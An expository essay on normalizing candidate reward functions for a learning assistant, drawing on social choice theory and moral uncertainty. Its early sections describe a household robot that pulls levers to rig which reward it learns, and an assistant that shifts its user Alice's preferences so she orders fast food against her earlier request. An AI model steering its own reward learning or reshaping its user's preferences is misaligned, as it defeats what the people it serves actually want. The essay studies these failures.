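# Normalizing candidate reward functions so that a learning assistant gains nothing by steering between them

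## Several possible rewards and no common unit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function takes a record of what the program did and what happened, and returns a number. In a game, that number can be the score, but for most other work somebody has to invent one. According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a designer typically writes something simple that seems to fit the user's goals, the program finds a behaviour that scores high but that the user never had in mind, and the designer adds another clause. Many researchers have therefore turned to programs that learn the reward function by asking people or watching them.

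A learning assistant may have to act before it has finished learning. Until then, it works with several candidate rewards that its human might hold and gives each a probability, called its credence. The candidates have no common unit, so adding them up requires deciding how much a point on each is worth. A rule for deciding this is called a normalization. Another problem is that the assistant's own actions can affect which candidate it ends up with, and some candidates are easier to score highly on than others. Normalization was not invented to solve this second problem, and it is not obvious that it helps.

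### A robot that may cook or wash

*Reward function learning: the value function*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, describes a household robot that does not know whether its owner bought it to cook or to wash. The room to the north holds two uncooked pizzas and the room to the south has a splatter of mud. The robot cooks the pizzas or cleans up the mud by entering the room. The cooking reward gives 0.5 points per pizza, and the washing reward gives 0.5 points for the mud. Both rewards subtract 0.05 points for every turn the robot stays on. The robot can switch itself off without penalty by walking into a wall.

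A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything the robot has done and seen so far. A policy's expected value on a reward function is the average total reward it would earn, with each possible course of events weighted by its probability. Nothing in this house is random, so here the expected value is just the total. A candidate reward function's peak is the highest expected value the learner could reach on it if it served that candidate alone. The peak is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for the cooking reward, reached by going north and switching off, and 0.45 for the washing reward, reached by going south and switching off.

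The robot begins with a credence of one half in each candidate, and two levers change these credences. The lever one square to the west settles the matter in favour of washing, and the lever two squares to the east settles it in favour of cooking. Only the last lever the robot touches counts. Armstrong admits that this hardly feels like learning, and says that this is exactly the problem.

Armstrong scores a policy by applying the credences at the end of the run to the reward for the whole run, from the first turn. The alternatives cause problems. A robot that counted only future reward would plan to cook and then walk to the cooking lever, but it would abandon the walk once it had cooked, because by then the lever could change only the value of things already done. A robot that scored each turn by that turn's credences would pull the cooking lever, cook, pull the washing lever, wash, and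 earn 1.05 points, which is more than either peak.

### Scale and zero point

A person's choices show only which of two things she prefers and, when she chooses between gambles, how strong her preferences are relative to one another. If a utility function (a numerical representation of her preferences) fits her choices, it fits them equally well when multiplied by any positive number or when any constant is added. Temperature scales are similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different degree sizes and different zero points, and no measurement can show that one scale is right and the other wrong.

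This freedom is harmless within one person's preferences, but it causes a problem when somebody adds two functions together. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, gives the example of Alice, who has a preference between coffee and tea, and Bob, who has one between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. The same problem arises with two hypotheses about what a single owner wants, so half the cooking reward plus half the washing reward means nothing until someone has chosen the units.

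Leaving the numbers unnormalized is also a choice of units, and it can be a bad one. Ecoffet and Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), consider an agent that splits its credence between moral theories and adds up their verdicts. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight just because its unit is smaller. Armstrong gives a more extreme example in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Someone who can create ten thousand people has a tiny credence in "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. Two to the power of ten thousand has more than three thousand digits, so that theory would determine the choice at almost any credence above zero.

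The constant here is added to the total reward for a whole run. Adding a constant on every turn has a different effect when the learner can choose how long the run lasts, because it changes the total by an amount that depends on the run's length. For example, the robot loses a twentieth of a point per turn, which is why it hurries.

### When the constants matter

Write Rᵢ for the total that candidate i assigns to a run, pᵢ for the learner's credence in that candidate at the end of the run, aᵢ for the positive number that sets its scale and bᵢ for the constant that sets its zero point. For a policy π, the learner's objective is the expected sum

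V(π) = E[ Σᵢ pᵢ (aᵢRᵢ + bᵢ) | π ]

and this splits into two parts:

V(π) = Σᵢ aᵢ E[ pᵢRᵢ | π ] + Σᵢ bᵢ E[ pᵢ | π ]

The part on the right contains only constants and expected credences, not rewards. If the expected credences are the same whichever policy the learner follows, that part is a fixed number, so the scales can affect which policy is best but the constants cannot.

Expected credences can stay put while the credences themselves jump about. Armstrong's *Learning and manipulating learning* has a coin decide between two rewards, after somebody has tossed it and before the learner has seen it. If the learner looks, its credence in the "heads" reward goes to 1 or to 0, equally often, and so averages one half. If it doesn't look, its credence stays at one half. Honest inquiry always has this property, since nobody can expect in advance that the evidence will push them one way rather than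 the other. But the learner might also pick the coin up and turn it to heads. Now the expected credence is 1, it got there because of what the learner did, and the argument for ignoring the constants has lost its premise. (Learning processes that allow this are riggable, in the vocabulary of Armstrong and colleagues.)

With two candidates the credences sum to one, so the right-hand part reduces to b₂ + (b₁ − b₂) E[ p₁ | π ]. The constants therefore affect the learner's choice of policy only through their difference, b₁ − b₂, which acts as a bonus, or a penalty if negative, for each unit of credence the learner shifts towards candidate 1.

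The table illustrates this for the robot. It gives the value of five plans under three versions of the washing reward: as Armstrong wrote it, multiplied by ten, and with one point added to the total. The cooking reward is the same in all three.

| Plan | Final credence in washing | As written | Washing × 10 | Washing + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and wash, touch no lever | ½ | 0.60 | 2.175 | 1.10 |
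| Cook only, touch no lever | ½ | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.95 |
| Wash only, touch no lever | ½ | 0.20 | 2.225 | 0.70 |
| Cook, then pull the cooking lever | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wash, then pull the washing lever | 1 | 0.35 | 3.50 | 1.35 |

Without the levers, only the top three rows remain. With the rewards as written, the robot does both jobs. If washing counts tenfold, it leaves the pizzas raw, because the two extra turns now lose more reward than cooking adds. So the scale affects the choice even when the robot can't change its own credences. The added point doesn't affect the choice, because it raises the value of all three plans by half a point.

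With the levers back in place and the rewards as written, the best plan is to cook and then walk over to the cooking lever, which earns 0.80. If one point is added to the washing reward, the best plan is to wash and pull the washing lever, which earns 1.35. The extra point doesn't change what an owner who wants washing prefers, because it goes to every run, whether the floor is clean or dirty. It only changes how much the robot collects for ending up with her.

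The robot uses the levers to steer, which means acting to change which candidate reward it learns, or which one its human holds, because one is easier to satisfy. The return on steering is the winning candidate's peak minus 0.05 for each turn of the detour to its lever. Cooking has a peak of 0.95 and a three-turn detour, so it returns 0.80. Washing has a peak of 0.45 and a two-turn detour, so it returns 0.35. However, "easier to satisfy" has no meaning of its own. Cooking is easier with these numbers, but washing becomes easier if somebody adds a point to its reward. Which way the robot steers therefore depends on a convention that no fact about the owner's preferences could settle.

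A second example from Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case. A child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The banker reward function gives 10 to every possible history and the doctor reward function gives 1, so nothing the child does can score better or worse under either function. The child still asks the mother, to get 10 instead of 1, even though that difference comes only from where each function's zero point is set.

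Philosophers who compare moral theories have mostly ignored additive constants, which is reasonable for their purposes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues remark in a footnote that comparisons across theories need only the differences in value between options, not the absolute levels. In another footnote, they assume that a person's credence in a theory is independent of their credence in the options, so choosing an option doesn't make a theory more likely. The remark about levels is correct under that assumption. But a robot whose levers affect which reward function it learns violates the assumption, so absolute levels matter again.

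It also matters whether the one half in front of each reward is a probability or a weight. Armstrong (2020), in *Probabilities, weights, sums*, points out that it could be the probability that this reward is the right one or a measure of how important the reward is, and that the two readings recommend the same behaviour as long as the learner will find out nothing more about which reward is right. In the house with levers, they recommend different behaviour. A robot that took one half as a fixed weight would cook, wash, collect 0.60 and have no reason to pull a lever, while one that takes it as a credence, and lets the levers change it, can get 0.80.

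### Changing the belief and changing the person

The levers act on the robot, and the owner still wants whatever she wanted when it arrived. A robot that has steered to cooking may therefore be wrong about what she wants, and anyone could show this by asking her.

An assistant can also raise the final credence in an easy candidate by making that candidate true. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than endlessly encouraging good habits, so it soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, and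 the assistant is right about what she now wants, so asking her would not reveal a problem. But when she made her original request, she might have found this outcome horrifying.

The two cases look alike in the formula, because pᵢ rises in both and the constant bᵢ comes with it. Better evidence about the owner can correct a false belief, but it can't resolve Alice's case, where somebody has to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice has the authority to judge what the assistant did.

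### Rules for a common scale

Several rules for choosing the units are in use. Each depends on how a candidate's values spread over the options, which for a learner are usually the policies it could follow.

- Range normalization sets each candidate's worst value to 0 and its best to 1.
- Mean-max normalization makes the gap between the average option and the best option equal for all candidates.
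- Variance normalization makes the variance of values across the options equal for all candidates.
- The Borda score keeps only a candidate's ranking, and gives each option the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.

The range rule and the Borda score fix both a zero point and a scale. The mean-max and variance rules, as worded here, fix only the scale. The missing zero point makes no difference as long as the learner cannot influence the credences. If it can, the designer must also choose a zero point, and setting it at the average option gives different results from setting it at the best one.

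In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) aim, among other goals, for a reward that depends on some event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event's probability. Here the event is one candidate reward function winning out over the others. A normalization would have to remove the motive using only a scale and a zero point for each candidate. The impossibility theorems of social choice theory already limit what any rule for aggregating preferences can do. The question is whether any such rule can make the learner indifferent to which candidate wins.

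## What social choice theory proved about normalized utilities, 1951 to 1999

Social choice theory, a branch of economics, studies how to combine several people's preferences into one group ranking of the options. Its results apply to a learning assistant if we treat the candidate rewards as the people and the policies as the options. Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known result in 1951, and it restricts the choice of a good rule much more than most people expect.

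### Arrow's theorem

Arrow had each person rank the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. He wanted a procedure that turns any list of such rankings, which economists call a profile, into a ranking for the group. He deliberately left out strength of preference, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*).

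The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in the form that later writers settled on:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives an answer for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the answer is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity (or weak Pareto): if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's.
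- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five.

Majority voting on each pair of options fails the ordering condition. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. The Borda score never produces a cycle, but it fails independence. Suppose voters give four options 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. If one voter ranks them ABCD and two rank them BACD, B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom, B drops to 6 and A wins, although no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

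### Why strength of preference does not help by itself

In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds when each person supplies a utility function, which records how strongly they prefer one option to another, instead of a ranking. He required the group's ranking to stay the same whenever somebody changed the scale or zero point of their own function.

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, give the reason in a line: it takes at least three measurements to compare gains. Suppose Ann gives A 10 points and B 0. Divide her numbers by ten and add 2, and A has 3 points and B has 2. Some rescaling of this kind turns any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order, so a pair of utilities contains no information except which is larger. A third option could show how strongly Ann prefers A to B. For instance, the gap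 between A and B might be a tenth of the gap between A and C. But independence forbids the group to look at C when it compares A with B. Under independence, then, a procedure that takes in numbers can do no more than one that takes in rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

Loosening independence a little doesn't change this. Suppose that when the group ranks any two options in a set of three, it may also use the utilities of the third. With four or more options, A and B belong to at least two such sets, one containing C and another containing D. The ranking of A against B must be the same in both, and d'Aspremont and Gevers show that it therefore can't depend on C or D.

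They also show that a common zero point without a common unit does not help, because it allows exactly the same procedures as no comparability at all. A common unit is enough, even without a common zero point. Given independence, a strong form of unanimity and equal treatment of persons, the only rule that relies on a common unit alone is to add up the utilities. This matches the case of a learner with fixed expected credences, whose choice depends on the scales of the reward functions but not on the constants added to them.

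A normalization is meant to derive a common unit from the utility functions themselves. The range rule, for example, uses the difference in utility between each person's best and worst options. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten leaves their normalized function unchanged, so Sen's theorem covers the range rule. It also covers the mean-max rule, the variance rule and the Borda score. Any normalization that ranks the options for every profile, respects unanimity and has no dictator must therefore violate independence. This holds even if the candidate reward functions have unequal credences. Under the range rule, a candidate with a credence of 0.99 is still not a dictator, because its ranking of two options is overridden when it gives them almost equal utility and the other candidate ranks them the opposite way, with a difference equal to its whole range.

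Arrow required a procedure to work for every profile of preferences because people choose the procedure before they know the preferences. A designer who fixes a normalization before the learner has formed its candidate rewards is in the same position. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that there is no reason to impose this requirement on moral criteria, because a criterion can rank given options in only one way. One might say the same of a candidate reward, since it is not a person who could have had other preferences, but the designer still has to choose the normalization without knowing the candidates.

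### A third option that nobody chooses

The violation has practical consequences even with two candidates. Suppose a learner gives credence 0.6 to candidate 1, which assigns 1 to option A and 0 to option B, and credence 0.4 to candidate 2, which assigns 0 to A and 1 to B. Both candidates already range from 0 to 1, so range normalization does not change them, and A has the higher expected value, 0.6 against 0.4 for B.

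We now add option C, which is worth −9 under candidate 1 and 0 under candidate 2. Candidate 1's values then run from −9 to 1, so the range rule adds 9 to each and divides the result by 10.

| Option | Candidate 1, normalized | Candidate 2, normalized | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now wins by 0.94 to 0.60, although nobody picks C and neither candidate's preference between A and B has changed. A's lead over B used to span candidate 1's whole range and now spans a tenth of it, so it counts for 0.06 in the total instead of 0.60.

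A less harmful C can also make B win. If C is worth −k to candidate 1, that candidate's preference for A counts for 0.6/(1 + k), which falls below 0.4 when k exceeds 0.5. At a credence of 0.99, k would have to exceed 98. At any credence below 1, a bad enough option can reverse the choice. Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore shift weight between candidates without giving the learner any evidence, and so can the learner itself if its actions determine which disasters are possible.

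Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same options, whereas this example adds an option. But the arithmetic is the same if C is there from the start and its value to candidate 1 falls from 0 to −9. (Arrow blurred the difference himself. He defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, where the options change and the preferences, on the natural reading, do not.)

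*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing as early as 1951 that adding or deleting a dominated option, one that is worse for everybody than some other option, can change the outcome under the range rule. The paper proposes a measure called FLAW, which takes each person's best and worst only from the undominated options. Both candidates prefer B to C, so C would no longer count and A would win again. But an undominated option can still change the winner. Suppose C is worth −9 to candidate 1 and 2 to candidate 2. C is now candidate 2's favourite, so it stays in, and the totals are 0.60 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.40 for C. Including C makes B win again, even though C itself is not chosen.

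Some theorists think that independence was never a reasonable demand. Pearce (2021) argues in *Individual and Social Welfare* that unreflective logical positivism led Arrow to impose it. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that "irrelevant" has two meanings. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between Bush and Gore, but their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, were not. These are good reasons to use people's views of a third option to judge how much they care about the other two, but they are much weaker when somebody with an interest in the outcome can add the third option.

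### Lying about preferences

In the Borda example, the first voter may have dishonestly moved B to the bottom to help A. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports.

Normalization stops one kind of misreport. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that it prevents people from outweighing everyone else by reporting extremely high utilities. If Ann multiplies all her numbers by a thousand, the range rule divides them by a thousand.

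Normalization does not stop a voter from misreporting how much she values the options between her best and worst. Suppose Ann has weight 0.6 and values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, while Ben has weight 0.4 and values B at 1 and the others at 0. If both are honest, A gets 0.60, B gets 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76, and B wins. If Ann claims that B is worth 0 to her, B gets only 0.40 and A wins. Her report still runs from 0 to 1, so normalizing leaves it unchanged, and she gets an outcome worth 1 to her instead of 0.6.

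Between 1973 and 1980, theorists worked out in stages whether a cleverer rule could prevent this. Some of the rules that can prevent it use chance. Under a unilateral rule, only one person's report affects the outcome. Under a duple rule, only two options, fixed in advance, can ever win. Under random dictatorship, one person is drawn at random, with fixed probabilities, and that person's favourite option wins.

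| Theorem | What people report | Outcome | Further conditions | Strategy-proof rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard 1973, Satterthwaite 1975 | Rankings (Gibbard also covers any other kind of message) | One option, without chance | At least three options can win | Dictatorship |
| Gibbard 1977 | Rankings without ties | A lottery over options | None | Mixtures of unilateral and duple rules |
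| Gibbard 1977 | Rankings without ties | A lottery over options | The winner is never worse for everybody than another option | Random dictatorship |
| Gibbard 1978 | Any message from a finite list | A lottery over options | None | Mixtures of unilateral and duple rules |
| Hylland 1980 | Numerical utilities | A lottery over options | At least three options, and an option that is everyone's favourite wins for certain | Random dictatorship |

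All of these theorems allow people to have any preferences of the relevant kind, and those that involve lotteries also assume that people judge a lottery by its expected utility.

Random dictatorship is strategy-proof. Ann's report matters only if she is drawn, and then the option she named as her favourite is chosen, so she gains nothing by naming any other. The method also needs no normalization, because it never adds one person's utility to another's.

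Random dictatorship ignores compromises. Dutta, Peters and Arunava Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, imagine a thousand people with a thousand different favourites who all agree on the second-best option. Random dictatorship never chooses it. The household robot would have the same problem if it flipped a coin when first switched on and served only the candidate that won. It would have no use for the levers, because the coin flip would be over before it could reach one. But averaged over the coin flip, it would earn 0.45 on the cooking reward and 0.20 on the washing reward. Doing both jobs would earn 0.85 and 0.35, so the coin flip is worse on both rewards, whatever units they use. Adjusting the probabilities can't avoid losses like this. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that the only strategy-proof rule that never picks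 a lottery when another would suit everyone better is plain dictatorship.

Hylland's theorem bears most directly on normalization. His paper stayed unpublished, but Dutta and colleagues state the result for utilities that already run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for a single best one. Nobody can inflate their scale, yet random dictatorship is still the only rule that meets the theorem's conditions.

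Dutta and colleagues offered a shorter proof than Hylland's, but Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) concede in an erratum that one step swaps two limits without justification. They repair the step by adding an assumption, for instance that an option everyone ranks last has no chance of winning. They could not show that any of the assumptions they proposed was unnecessary. Ties are a further problem for random dictatorship, because a dictator with two favourites does not determine the outcome. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no way of choosing the outcome in such cases is both efficient and strategy-proof.

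There are narrow exceptions. The proof by Dutta and colleagues relies on people who like their second choice almost as much as their first, and restricting utilities to coarse steps rules such people out. If utilities can only be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, their example of a strategy-proof rule for two people and three options can give a compromise option a probability of up to one fifth. With steps of 1/128, the limit in that example falls to 1/129, and they prove that as the steps shrink, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship. Another exception comes from restricting which profiles can occur. In *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) find attractive strategy-proof rules for profiles in which some option beats every other by majority vote. They show that with an odd number of voters, the restriction can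 be relaxed essentially no further.

These theorems are about people who report their own preferences, such as the raters whose judgments developers use to train a model. Steering is a different problem, because candidate reward functions don't report anything and the learner changes how much weight each one gets. A rule can be strategy-proof for everyone who reports and still let the learner change those weights. Random dictatorship does this if it draws a candidate using the learner's credences at the end of the run.

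### Relative utilitarianism

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) apply weakened versions of Arrow's conditions to preferences over lotteries and prove that exactly one rule satisfies them. That rule, relative utilitarianism, normalizes each person's utilities by their range and then adds them up. Dhillon and Mertens describe the main change to Arrow's conditions as dropping the part of independence that made group preferences insensitive to how strongly people feel.

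Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They build on a theorem of John Harsanyi's from 1955. If the individuals and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group respects unanimity, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights. They could be tiny for people with bad taste, or large for people whose preferences are unusual. Börgers and Choo measure the weights by asking how much of one person's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst the group would give up to improve another person's chance, and they add three conditions:

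- Separability: the rate of exchange between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning those that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the remaining options.
- Anonymity: the rule treats everyone alike.

Separability rules out extra weight for unusual preferences, since a preference is unusual only by comparison with other people's. Invariance then rules out penalties for bad taste, and anonymity makes all the weights equal.

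Invariance is a weaker form of Arrow's independence condition. Arrow treats every other option as irrelevant when the group compares A with B, whereas Börgers and Choo treat an option as irrelevant only if it is redundant. In the example with two candidates, an option worth 0.5 to both would be redundant, because each values it the same as a coin toss between A and B. Adding it would not change the range rule's result. Option C is not redundant, because no lottery between A and B is worth −9 to candidate 1. The third-option trick is therefore compatible with every condition that leads to relative utilitarianism.

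Börgers and Choo's theorem requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, although they say the second requirement is there for purely mathematical reasons. They prove it only for a specially constructed set of profiles and leave open whether a natural version exists for all profiles. The theorem doesn't cover a learner with only two candidates. It also doesn't cover the child's banker and doctor rewards. Each of these gives every history the same value, so its best and worst values are equal and the range rule would have to divide by zero.

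Edi Karni (1998) also derived the rule, using a single profile and assuming that a given chance of the best outcome instead of the worst is worth the same to everybody. Uzi Segal (2000) kept the preferences fixed and varied the resources that the group has to divide. Amrita Dhillon published another derivation in 1998, but Börgers and Choo found errors in both its main theorem and the proof, and they don't know whether it can be repaired. In *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), Florian Brandl extended the rule to people who disagree about probabilities as well as values, replacing Arrow's condition with one called independence of redundant acts. The group adopts the average of the individual beliefs and the sum of the 0-to-1 utilities.

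*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) has the derivation that is easiest to follow. Suppose two people have opposite preferences between two lotteries, the preferences are equally strong on the 0-to-1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark require the group to be indifferent as well. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Since one person's gain equals the other's loss, the group can be indifferent only if the two people have the same weight.

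But this argument assumes the 0-to-1 scale from the start, as its measure of equal strength. A person's choices would look the same if another measure were the right one. Karni and Weymark acknowledge this, calling their choice of measure a normative judgment and their arguments for it contentious.

### Why zero and one?

Amartya Sen had already raised the difficulty in 1970. The zero-one rule seems fair because it treats everyone alike, but other rules also treat everyone alike. One of his alternatives sets the worst option to 0 and makes all the values add up to 1. He saw no reason to think either rule was fairer, and the two can lead to different choices.

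Suppose candidate 1 again has credence 0.6 and assigns 1 to A, 0.9 to C and 0 to B, while candidate 2 assigns 1 to B and 0 to the others. Under the range rule, A wins with 0.60, against 0.54 for C and 0.40 for B. The sum rule divides candidate 1's values by 1.9, which lowers A's score to about 0.32 and C's to about 0.28, so B wins with 0.40. Candidate 1 loses weight under the sum rule because it gives high values to two options instead of one. More recent rules use different ideas. In 2021, for example, Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber proposed scaling utilities so that a little extra income is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line.

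Sen's other objection was that people's utilities may not actually have equal ranges. Some people might get less out of life than others even at their best, and a planner might want to take that into account. Karni and Weymark accept that their rule treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even when they don't. Following the economist Lionel Robbins, they defend this as an ethical principle.

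In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the zero-one rule is correct if well-being is nothing more than the satisfaction of preferences. On that view, two people who both have their favourite outcome must be equally well off, and so must two people who both have their worst. Only the zero-one rule is consistent with both requirements. Hausman did not like the comparisons that result, and he took them as a reason to doubt that well-being is just the satisfaction of preferences.

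It is unclear how much of this carries over to a learner. A candidate reward has no well-being apart from the values it assigns, so Hausman's condition seems to fit it better than it fits a person. But equal ranges are appealing because they treat people equally, and the robot's owner is one person. The cooking and washing rewards are two guesses about her, and nobody is wronged if one guess has a wider range than the other. If she would care far more about dinner than about the floor, giving both guesses the same range misrepresents her.

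## Range and Borda scoring of moral theories, 2000 to 2019

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces its problem with the example of Alice, who has £20 that could buy her a restaurant meal or pay for mosquito nets to protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know this and still not know whether morality requires her to give the money away. Her problem has the same structure as the household robot's. She has a credence in each of several moral theories, which correspond to the robot's candidate rewards, and she must act before she knows which theory is right.

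Philosophers in this field score options by their choice-worthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. If CWᵢ(A) is the choice-worthiness of option A on theory i and pᵢ is the credence in that theory, the expected choice-worthiness of A is

Σᵢ pᵢ CWᵢ(A)

and the most widely defended rule is to choose the option for which this sum is highest.

The rule runs into two difficulties. First, some theories rank options without measuring the gaps between them. Kant's ethics plausibly makes murder worse than lying and lying worse than failing to help someone, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. Second, theories that do measure the gaps each use their own unit. Utilitarianism adds up well-being, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to the badly off, for instance by taking the square root of each person's lifetime well-being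 before adding. If we match their units on a case where they agree, such as the value of saving a second life in addition to a first, the exchange rate depends on whose life is saved. If a drug gives a sixteen-year-old nine more years, the gain is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If the patient is sixty-four, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

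Some philosophers concluded that trying to put moral theories on a common scale was hopeless. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that a person should just follow the theory most likely to be right.

### Lockhart's principle

In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which treats each theory's best available option as equally right and each theory's worst available option as equally wrong. This is range normalization, repeated for each decision. He makes an exception for a theory that rates all the options equally. He treats every option as maximally right under that theory, so it does not affect the choice.

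Suppose Alice splits her credence evenly between a theory that gives options A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and one that gives them 0, 90 and 100. If she averages the raw numbers, C wins with 50 to B's 49.5. After range normalization, B wins with 0.9, while A and C each score 0.5. This seems right, because B is nearly the best option on both theories.

Lockhart defended the principle as fair competition, arguing that moral theories should be treated like qualified voters in an election, who count equally however strongly they feel. Andrew Sepielli objected that we owe fairness to people and cannot be unfair to a theory. He argued that if little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way.

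MacAskill and colleagues accept this objection if the principle is meant to describe how theories really compare. But they think fairness matters if there is no fact about how theories compare, because a person still has to choose units, and that choice can settle everything in advance. Take average and total utilitarianism, which measure a population by its average and its total well-being. If we match their units in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines the answer to nearly every real question about population, since the real world has billions of people. Average utilitarianism determines nearly all the answers if we instead match the units in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. Both choices are arbitrary, so there is good reason to look for a rule that gives equally credible theories equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues argue that equalizing variance does this better than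 the range rule.

### Sepielli's objections

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, criticized Lockhart's principle on several grounds. The principle can't represent a decision as more serious on one theory than on another. If only a pinprick is at stake according to utilitarianism, but a killing is at stake according to a rights-based theory, both theories still get the same range. When there are just two options and two theories that disagree, the principle always picks the option ranked higher by the theory with more credence, whatever the stakes. Lockhart wanted to show that moral hedging is possible, but his principle doesn't allow it in these decisions.

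The principle also compares the same two theories differently on different occasions. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, considers this one of the principle's fatal drawbacks, because someone who follows it can knowingly take a course of action that every theory she takes seriously ranks below another. The table shows how this can happen to someone with credence 0.6 in theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2 who makes one choice on Monday and another on Tuesday.

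| Day | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Total after range normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | P | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Monday | Q | 0 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Tuesday | R | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Tuesday | S | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Tuesday | T | −90 | 0 | 0 |

She chooses P and then S. If values add up across days, that pair is worth 1 on each theory, while Q and R together would have been worth 10 on each. On Monday, a point on theory 1 counted as much as ten points on theory 2. On Tuesday, the disastrous option T stretched theory 1's range, so a point on theory 1 counted as much as a hundredth of a point on theory 2.

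In response to the complaints about stakes and inconsistency, MacAskill and colleagues argue that a rule for deciding between incomparable theories doesn't include any claim about how the theories compare, so it can't be wrong about that. I don't think this reply would help the person in the table.

Each theory ranks Q and R above P and S in its own units, so the verdict doesn't depend on any comparison between theories. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the problem with Lockhart's approach also affects the Borda score, variance normalization and the policy of following one's favourite theory.

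Sepielli considered, but did not endorse, a repair that uses the best and worst of all conceivable options instead of the available ones. This keeps the exchange rate fixed. But the repaired principle gives no answer for most forms of consequentialism, which have no best or worst conceivable option because one can always add another happy or miserable person. Like Sen on the zero-one rule, Sepielli also found the choice of best and worst arbitrary, and asked why one shouldn't equalize the best and the average instead.

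### Theories as voters

In 2016, William MacAskill proposed using voting theory when a person is unsure which moral theory is right. The person treats each theory as a voter, gives it votes in proportion to their credence in it, and looks for a good voting rule. This suits theories that only rank options, because most elections collect only rankings.

Two obvious rules for choosing under moral uncertainty, following the most credible theory and choosing the option most likely to be best, ignore too much information. MacAskill and colleagues describe a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent, but if she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can convict (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit (C). She has credence 0.35 in a form of utilitarianism that ranks the options ABC from best to worst, 0.34 in a common-sense morality that ranks them BCA, and 0.31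 in a duty-based theory that ranks them CBA. Under both rules she should convict, even though the retrial is almost as likely to be best and she is certain that it is at least second best.

Voting theorists often favour Condorcet methods, which elect any option that beats every other one head to head. These methods give the right answer in the judge's case, because B beats both A and C. MacAskill objects that they violate Updating Consistency, his requirement that raising the credence in a theory, and shrinking the others in proportion, should never make the outcome worse on that theory's own ranking. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he gives this as his key reason for preferring the Borda score.

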